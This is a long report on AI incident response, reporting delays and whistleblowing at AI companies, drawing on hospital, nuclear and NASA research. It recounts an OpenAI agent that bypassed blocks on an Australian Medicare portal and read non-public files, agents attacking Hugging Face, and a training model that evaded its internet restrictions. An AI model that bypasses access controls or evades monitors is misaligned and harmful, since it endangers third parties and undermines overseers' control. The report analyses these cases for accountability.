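On 18 June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it hit blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures from the public health insurance scheme. The agent got around the blocks, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. This agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

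OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search billions of old training and test runs. Documents the government later released in parliament allow a fairly exact breakdown of the delay.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | 55 days at most |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
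| From the email to the portal's closure | 10 to 15 September | Between 5 and 6 days |

OpenAI spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first can prevent false warnings, which waste recipients' time. But Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took less than a week to confirm the flaw and shut the site. If OpenAI had sent a preliminary warning on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same speed, the portal would have closed about four weeks earlier.

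The agency also lost time, as OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and they first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until 19 September. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents that did not include this one. Cases that affect third parties go on what the company calls its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

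OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

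Organisations other than AI companies also have long delays. An audit found that Services Australia itself took 50 days or more to report 117 (71%) of its 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That is longer than the 29 days OpenAI spent checking its facts, although these reports were of a different kind, mostly about criminals who had tricked customers into giving up their passwords.

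OpenAI says it is using 7,000 dedicated GPUs to review about 50 petabytes of old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That would come to more than $180 million over a year. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Kwon also told the inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now goes to improving alignment. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6% for safety, which is a share of research computing only.

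### Bug bounties and companies' own ratings

A bug bounty is a cheaper way to find faults, because the company pays outsiders only for the problems they report. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public contest found a universal jailbreak, which is evidence that such programmes can find serious faults in AI safeguards. However, the contest measured how hard the safeguard was to break, not whether customers were safer once Anthropic knew about the jailbreak. Counts of bounty reports are also subject to detection bias, since higher rewards attract more people to look for faults in the same product.

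Bounties need staff to read the reports. The Services Australia inbox worked much like a bounty's, and a genuine warning sat unread for a day and a half among the hoaxes such inboxes attract. If a company raises its rewards without hiring people to sort the reports, it may take longer to reach the important ones. Outsiders can also only test systems they can access. They had no access to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so no reward would have led them to the fault.

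The share of companies that rate their AI incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field. This might mean that response teams had become worse or hadn't kept up with the number of AI products. It might also mean that companies had experienced more incidents and judged themselves more realistically. On 6 July, OpenAI's responders might reasonably have rated their work as excellent because they had just closed a serious hole within about a day of finding it, but the agents were back on the internet two days later.

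### Does more monitoring reduce harm?

Monitoring clearly reduces harm when a fault keeps hurting people until somebody fixes it. If the airline's chatbot makes 1,000 false promises a day, a team that repairs it in three days instead of ten prevents 7,000 of them. OpenAI limited harm in the same way when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Much of the damage from a break-in may be done before anyone can respond. The agent seems to have got into the Medicare portal within about an hour, so an alarm the next day would have come too late to keep it out. But if Services Australia had responded to that alarm as it eventually did, the portal would have closed more than 11 weeks earlier, giving other attackers less time to find the flaw. Monitoring can prevent a break-in if there are warning signs beforehand and somebody acts on them. There were such signs for weeks before the attack on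 Hugging Face.

There is some evidence that OpenAI now detects problems faster. In July, its alarm came almost eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. In September, the alarm came 15 minutes after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. These are only two incidents involving different behaviour, and OpenAI supplied the times for both. The new monitoring is still the most likely reason for such a large difference.

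It is much less clear whether harmful incidents have become rarer. OpenAI has notified 100 or more organisations, but that number depends on how thoroughly it searched as well as how badly its models behaved. OpenAI could separate the two by running the same detector over equal-sized random samples of runs from before and after July. It could then measure the models' behaviour by the number of attempted break-ins per million runs, and its monitoring by the share of those attempts that staff or automatic controls stopped before they reached another organisation.

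## Why staff speak up or stay silent: evidence from other industries

OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. AI companies publish too little for anyone to measure how often staff notice a danger and no one acts on it. Researchers have studied the same problem for decades in hospitals, factories and nuclear plants.

### From noticing a problem to seeing it fixed

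A concern changes a decision only if an employee notices a problem, judges it worth raising, expects more good than harm from raising it, and tells someone with authority, who then acts. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, about 33% of problems lead to action. If one step succeeds only 20% of the time and the others stay at 80%, the figure drops to about 8%. Even if the other four steps always succeeded, it would rise only to 20%. A company therefore gains most by finding and improving its weakest step.

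Staff need time and information to notice problems. *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures* (2003), which the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson co-wrote, describes how staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before a specialist reviewed her case and cancelled the procedure as unsuitable. The hospital had the necessary information, but it hadn't reached the staff who needed it. Rewards for speed make problems even harder to notice, because people who stop to check get less done.

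An employee who notices something odd must decide whether it matters. A bonus tied to a launch date gives them a reason to read an ambiguous sign as harmless. If managers mock false alarms, staff will wait for stronger evidence, which may come too late.

Next, the employee weighs how others are likely to respond. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson points out that people who admit an error or ask for help may look incompetent and lose promotions, raises or good assignments. The benefits of speaking up mostly go to other people.

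Suppose an engineer values preventing a fault at 10 points and sees a 20% chance that her report will lead to a repair. She also sees a 10% chance of a penalty that would lose her 30 points. Her expected loss of 3 points exceeds her expected benefit of 2, so she stays silent. She would report the fault if the chance of a penalty were halved or the chance of a repair were doubled. A promise not to punish staff is therefore only one way to get them to speak up.

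An employee with a concern must also reach somebody who can act on it. Most employees tell their own manager, who may lack the power to stop a project or may suffer for passing on bad news. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* mentions the belief that reporting misconduct is futile because management won't change anything. If managers visibly fix a problem, or even explain why they decided not to, reporting looks more worthwhile to the next person.

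### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Edmondson joined a team counting medication errors in hospitals. Trained investigators measured the errors, while she measured the quality of leadership and teamwork in each unit. She expected better-run units to make fewer errors. But across eight units, the investigators detected more errors where staff rated their unit and nurse manager more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper.

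CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best hospital units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. Edmondson then had a second researcher interview and observe the staff without knowing her results or hypothesis. In the two units with the most recorded errors, nurses said mistakes were natural and normal to document. In the two units where people hardly ever reported errors, nurses expected punishment, and one said that "heads will roll". Edmondson concluded that the investigators had missed errors in those units because nurses were protecting themselves.

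Detection bias could explain the whole gap. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so the study can't show whether the open units were safer or more dangerous.

The study also covered only eight units, so a correlation had to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual statistical test, and one unusual unit could change the result. The units' work differed too. One nurse said that because the drugs were so toxic, she was never afraid to tell her manager about a mistake. This suggests that the danger of the work may have affected openness as well as the number of errors.

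Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the effect was local to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. A company-wide average could therefore look good even if the team that prepares releases is afraid to speak up.

### Psychological safety in 51 teams

For her 1999 study, Edmondson collected survey answers from 427 people at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. Their 51 teams included sales, production, management and product development. Respondents rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", including one about whether colleagues would hold a mistake against them. They also rated their team's performance and its learning behaviour, meaning how much its members sought feedback, discussed errors and asked for help.

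She also asked two or three managers who received each team's work to rate the team's learning and performance. The table gives the correlations with psychological safety. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

| | Rated by the team | Rated by outside managers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Performance | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The relationships were weaker when outsiders did the rating. People who like their team may give it high marks for everything, which would inflate the correlations in the first column. The second column is better evidence, and its correlations are still substantial.

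Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, even when she controlled for the teams' confidence in their abilities. Confidence was not associated with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. An expert team may therefore still hide its mistakes if members fear one another's reactions.

Psychological safety was also higher in teams whose leaders coached them (a correlation of 0.63) and whose company gave them enough resources and information (0.70). Managers can change both, but these correlations can't show that doing so would raise psychological safety, because a team that already talks openly may also rate its leader more generously. The study measured performance by how well teams satisfied the people who used their work, so the results aren't direct evidence about safety.

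### Safety climate and injuries

Research on safety climate comes closer to measuring harm, because it compares employees' views with accidents and injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined studies from settings such as factories, hospitals, building sites and oil rigs. In its model, climate affects what workers know about safety and how much they care about it, which changes their behaviour and, in turn, affects accidents. Workers' knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, while a group's shared safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries.

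*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three such meta-analyses, including the one by Christian and colleagues. The correlation between climate and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, so workplaces with better climates tended to have fewer of them. Climate accounted for roughly 5% to 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries. If both measures follow a bell curve, 57% to 63% of workplaces with above-average climates would have fewer accidents or injuries than average, compared with 50% if there were no link.

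The correlations with safe behaviour were larger, from 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported their own behaviour. Those who wanted to make a good impression may have exaggerated both their employer's commitment and their own care.

Many studies also surveyed workers after the injuries had happened. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues separated these studies from those that measured climate first. The table gives their main correlations, which they corrected for errors in measuring climate.

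| What came first | What came later | Results combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | The group's safety climate | 10 | −0.29 |
| The group's safety climate | Injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Perceived commitment of managers to safety | Injuries | 10 | −0.30 |
| Perceptions of safety reporting | Injuries | 3 | −0.30 |

Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. But Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap heavily, so the evidence doesn't establish which effect is stronger. It is consistent with each affecting the other. For example, workers who see a colleague break an arm may think less of management even if managers have changed nothing.

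Measuring safety climate before injuries happen doesn't prove that a poor climate causes them. A factory with old machines might have frequent injuries and unhappy workers year after year, which would produce the same pattern. Climate also became a weaker predictor when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The strength of the link varied so much between studies that some workplaces may have none. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study in which workers' safety behaviour predicted the next year's accidents but safety climate did not.

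Unreported injuries also complicate these results. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers in good climates report more of their injuries, the results understate the benefit of a good climate.

Workplaces with better safety reporting had fewer later injuries, although this finding is based on only three results. In Edmondson's hospital study, open units recorded more errors. Both findings can be true, because openness raises the number of known faults at first and may reduce harm later, once someone fixes them.

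### Nuclear plants

Nuclear accidents are too rare to compare across plants, so researchers and regulators rely on smaller events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant workers to be able to raise concerns without retaliation. It strengthened its checks for weak safety culture after inspectors found damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

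Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff at 63 sites, covering 97% of US nuclear plants, and received 2,876 responses, about 46 per site. They call their subject safety culture, although their questionnaire measured safety climate. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance at the time of the survey and a year later. These included unplanned reactor shutdowns, human errors, inspection findings and workplace accidents.

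Sites with better scores also performed better on several measures. This is stronger evidence than most surveys provide, because the sample covers almost a whole industry and many of the outcomes come from official records. However, Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily miss a real effect. They also made at least 22 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance even if climate had no effect.

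Inspection findings may also reflect detection bias, since inspectors might look harder at a plant with a bad reputation. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's safety institute. They knew the plants well and had excellent access to data, but they also had an interest in showing that safety culture is worth measuring.

One of their measures was the number of concerns people reported directly to the NRC. A sharp increase could mean that workers no longer trust the plant's own channels, so a report to a regulator can suggest something different about a workplace than a report to a manager.

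### Internal reports and lawsuits

US law requires listed companies to have an internal whistleblowing system, but companies differ greatly in how they use it, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 of these companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting hotlines and software. They counted a company as a more active user if it received more reports, the reports had more detail, and managers reviewed more of them.

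Companies that used their internal reporting systems more actively had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. SHRM's *Whistleblowers* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, in which greater use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in total settlements over three years. Ethical Systems specifies that these figures are for a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

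A company that would otherwise face 100 lawsuits and pay $50 million would thus face 93 and pay about $40 million. The larger fall in payments would make sense if reports let managers deal with problems while they are still small. Stubben and Welch argue in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) that a large number of reports suggests that management is trying to address problems early, not that the company has more of them.

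But better-run companies might have had fewer lawsuits anyway. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies used their systems less if they were growing fast, had weaker governance and internal controls, or showed signs of manipulating their earnings. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, but managers' honesty is hard to measure. A company that expects to be sued may also discourage staff from putting complaints in writing, which would reverse cause and effect.

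The outcome is also a company's legal cost, which leaves out most of the harm to other people because that harm never reaches a court. A hotline might reduce lawsuits by preventing misconduct, or by helping a company settle complaints before they become public. The reports covered matters like theft, harassment and financial manipulation, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous products. NAVEX has a commercial interest in the result, and its customers may differ from companies that use another system or run their own.

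Ordering employees to file more reports probably wouldn't produce the same benefit. If a company told each team to file ten reports a year, it might get ten trivial ones from each, and reviewers would have less time for a serious one.

### The Columbia disaster

NASA engineers raised a concern before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia but did not get the decision they wanted. About 82 seconds after the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film didn't show how badly the wing was damaged. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff had made three separate requests for better images of the shuttle in orbit.

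Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the impact, asked his managers to seek outside help. Part of the problem was that his request went through engineering management instead of the mission's chain of command, so the people running the flight treated it as something engineers would like to have rather than something they urgently needed. The head of the mission management team found no formal requirement for the images and ended one request to the military without asking Rocha's team.

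Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later said he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

Without images, the engineers had to estimate the damage using a computer model designed for much smaller debris. They concluded, with large uncertainties, that the shuttle could probably land safely. A manager left out most of those uncertainties when summarising the analysis for the mission's leaders. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

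The engineers had noticed the problem, judged it serious and told managers. The investigation board criticized NASA for making them prove the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. The engineers needed the images to prove the danger, but managers wanted proof before they would request the images. The danger had also come to seem ordinary, because foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier missions with usable pictures and those shuttles had landed.

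In a 2013 talk, Edmondson said Rocha had lacked an inclusive leader, one who is accessible, asks for people's views and admits to being fallible. Such a leader makes it easier to speak up. Asking for objections also makes it harder to stay silent, because an employee who says nothing has to withhold an answer. Edmondson also described research on hospital units in which she and her colleagues discarded leaders' self-ratings because they were always good. An executive's claim that their own company is open deserves the same caution.

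A more inclusive leader might have listened to Rocha, but the board also blamed NASA's structure, including safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for money and lacked independent authority. Even employees who trust everyone on their team may have no way to reach the person who makes the decision.

### How far this applies to AI companies

The hospital studies and the Columbia case resemble AI work in that the people who noticed a danger were not the people it would hurt. An AI engineer who reports a weak safeguard may protect a stranger and may never find out whether anyone was hurt, whereas a factory worker who reports a broken machine guard protects their own hands.

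Factory injuries are also much easier to count than AI failures. Christian and colleagues cite 5,804 work-related deaths and 4.1 million non-fatal injuries and illnesses in the United States in 2006. Severe AI failures are far rarer, and people often disagree about whether something was a failure at all. A broken arm is easy to recognise, but the testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off could not agree on what was wrong. AI staff may therefore find it harder to judge a problem than to find the courage to mention it, and psychological safety alone won't help them work out which odd behaviour matters.

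AI companies could copy the nuclear industry and count smaller events, such as agents leaving their permitted environment, safeguards failing after launch, and staff wrongly dismissing alarms. But the NRC collects the same data from every plant, while AI developers decide for themselves what to record. With data from only six frontier developers, a correlation between safety climate and incidents would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test, far higher than any correlation in the research on injuries.

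A study of 50 teams within one company would need a correlation of only about 0.28 to reach statistical significance. Researchers could survey the teams before launch, then have outsiders check the same number of records from each team for faults. If they instead counted the faults that teams reported themselves, the most open teams could look the worst, which is the problem Edmondson found in hospitals.

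The timing of a survey would matter too. If OpenAI's employees gave its safety climate a low rating after the Hugging Face breach, the breach might have caused the low rating. An annual survey could also go out of date quickly at a company that often reorganises its teams and releases a new model every month or two.

Everyday faults may be a poor guide to disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake if its chatbot gave fewer rude or inaccurate answers while its agents became better at breaking into computer systems. We therefore can't use the correlations between safety climate and injuries to estimate how much a better safety culture would reduce the risk of an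 AI catastrophe.

A company could test whether warnings reach the people who decide on releases by planting harmless faults in products awaiting launch. In half the review meetings, chosen at random, the leader would ask everyone present for their strongest reason to delay. Researchers would record how many faults staff noticed, how many they raised, how many reached the person with authority over the release, and how many that person ordered fixed. If staff noticed 40 of 50 faults and raised 35, but only five reached that person, the company would need a better way to pass warnings on more than another campaign urging employees to speak up.

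## Raising safety concerns inside AI companies

An engineer at an AI company who finds a weak safeguard has to weigh the chance that reporting it will get it fixed against the chance of being punished, as a nurse or a NASA engineer does. She may also own shares in the company, have signed agreements to stay silent, and believe that her employer's work could decide humanity's future.

### What employees stand to lose

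AI developers pay staff partly in equity, which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, so he left with none, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Employees with vested equity may also hesitate to speak publicly, because a warning that frightens investors lowers the value of their own and their colleagues' shares.

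Contracts can also keep people quiet. A confidentiality agreement bars employees from revealing secrets, such as an unpublished test result, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if everything they say is already public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, cites Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a book about the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

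Staff may fear for their careers even when no contract stops them from speaking. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company for subpoenaing groups that wanted stricter AI rules. He wrote that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Achiam's criticism was mild ("this doesn't seem great"), so junior colleagues with harsher criticism may fear worse consequences.

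AI safety is also a small profession. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had come from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at UK AISI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. An employee who raises a concern could offend people who later assess their work or job applications at another organisation. But knowing people elsewhere also lets an employee check a worry with an outside specialist, although doing so can easily break confidentiality rules.

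A shared sense of mission can encourage staff to report problems or to stay silent. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces Coxon's resignation post in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to report a fault, but also a reason to play down one that would delay a launch if they think a less careful rival would benefit.

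### OpenAI's exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. For many of them, that equity was most of what they had earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell who was keeping quiet because of it. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019.

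Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would handle very advanced AI responsibly. He estimated that the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

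Such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. If a former employee believes that criticising the company carries a 5% chance of losing $2 million in equity, the expected loss is $100,000, and the criticism may achieve nothing. OpenAI changed its exit terms soon after Vox's report, but the dispute had no visible effect on a release. Kokotajlo was worried about where the company was heading, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that week.

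In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The signatories wanted companies to give up agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risks, and to allow open criticism as long as staff protect trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was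 crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The signatories sought changes to procedures rather than to a particular launch.

### OpenAI's written policy

In January 2026 OpenAI published revised rules for staff who want to raise concerns. Employees can go to their manager, the Legal or Compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline run since April 2024. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), they can also report to any government authority without telling the company first. The policy bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating somebody, but exempts "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a bad review after complaining may therefore find it hard to prove that the review was retaliation.

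OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. If an engineer reports that a colleague deliberately broke company policy by skipping a safety test, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally sends an update within 30 days.

If she instead reports that the test is too weak, the Compliance team asks specialists whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may decide that it was a properly made business decision, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

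The difference makes sense because colleagues can honestly disagree about how strong a test should be. But the testers who felt that the 2025 GPT-4o update was slightly off had no misconduct to report, and a review of who made the decision, and with what information, might not have settled whether they were right.

The policy also falls short of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. The hotline goes to the company's Compliance team, so employees can't use it to reach the board directly. The hotline hides employees' names, but a technical complaint may identify its author if only a few people know about the fault. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) adds that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

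According to the European Union appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law there may protect public disclosure in a few situations, such as when the public faces imminent danger. The policy does not commit OpenAI to publishing how many safety concerns it receives or how many change a decision.

### An open letter and two resignations

Staff can reduce their personal risk by raising concerns together. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter about slowing the development of the most capable AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

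A company would struggle to punish nearly 400 people for signing a letter it supports, so the letter is poor evidence that staff feel free to contradict their leaders. OpenAI paused some training in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic delayed training in November. The letter may have contributed to these decisions, but the Hugging Face breach in July gave both companies a more urgent reason to slow down.

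Coxon went further than the letter in his resignation post in September, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked for three years in total, of acting irresponsibly and gambling with people's lives. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and found its efforts sincere. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than humans unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying The Wall Street Journal's account.

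Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a whistleblower and quotes him saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". But Coxon also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He was warning about the industry's direction and reported no specific wrongdoing. His criticism is more credible because he gave up his Anthropic shares to make it, though he still owns equity in OpenAI.

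Anthropic had no immediate comment on Coxon's departure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. When a senior employee can say this in public, colleagues may feel safer doing the same. Days later Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman agreed. No evidence links later delays at Anthropic or OpenAI to Coxon.

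David Robinson's complaint was more specific to one company, OpenAI. According to Globes, an Israeli newspaper, he had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned around the end of September 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

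Robinson objected to the company's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). One of his examples was the model in training that got around its internet restrictions in September. The monitor was supposed to block the model automatically, but it only alerted staff. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where designers assume that people and machines will fail and add extra layers of protection.

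OpenAI answered that it was working more with outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had just cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts in its favour. But Robinson was objecting to a way of working that finds many faults only after they have caused trouble, and holding back one model doesn't settle whether he was right. His essay is not known to have changed any release.

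Other safety staff have left with vaguer warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He didn't give a specific reason for leaving, so outsiders couldn't check his account or act on it.

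Resignations attract attention, but they also remove the people most likely to object next time. Suppose 15 members of a 30-person safety team think that launches are too rushed. If ten of them resign, the share who think so falls from half to a quarter without anyone changing their mind. This may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team, left in May, and Fortune (2024) lists eight later departures, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told the magazine that nearly half of the staff working on AI's long-term risks had left.

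### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 11 September 2026, as employees discussed Coxon's post, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. On 1 October OpenAI announced it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI.

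OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of, among other things, passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the reports didn't identify the material or who had received it. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) includes a fuller version of the company's statement, which also mentions violations of its policies on "accessing" information.

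The three researchers gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and gave him no details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so people can monitor it. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

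Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She said that she later asked IT to remove her access but it didn't, and that the executive's messages appeared among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information about harder-to-monitor models to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that staff had developed rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep its promise to embed outside assessors.

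OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three fired researchers had broken "clear policies" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It said it forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company would not give details because it keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

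Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the two statements. The January policy clearly forbade unauthorised disclosure to third parties, but Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, so whether he broke the policy depends on what his managers had authorised. Their instructions and his messages would show this, but neither side has published them. OpenAI may also have found something that the researchers left out of their letter.

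A similar dispute followed an earlier case, in which OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a document with outside researchers after removing sensitive parts, and that OpenAI had told him a memo to the board about weak security was one reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal. Both cases involved safety staff whose contact with outsiders was part of the dispute.

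Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, their colleagues may have become more cautious. A researcher who would have phoned METR in September may now ask a lawyer first, or not call at all. Clear written permission would reduce this effect with little effort. For example, OpenAI could list the types of test results that staff may share with an approved assessor, and name a manager who must answer other requests within a day.

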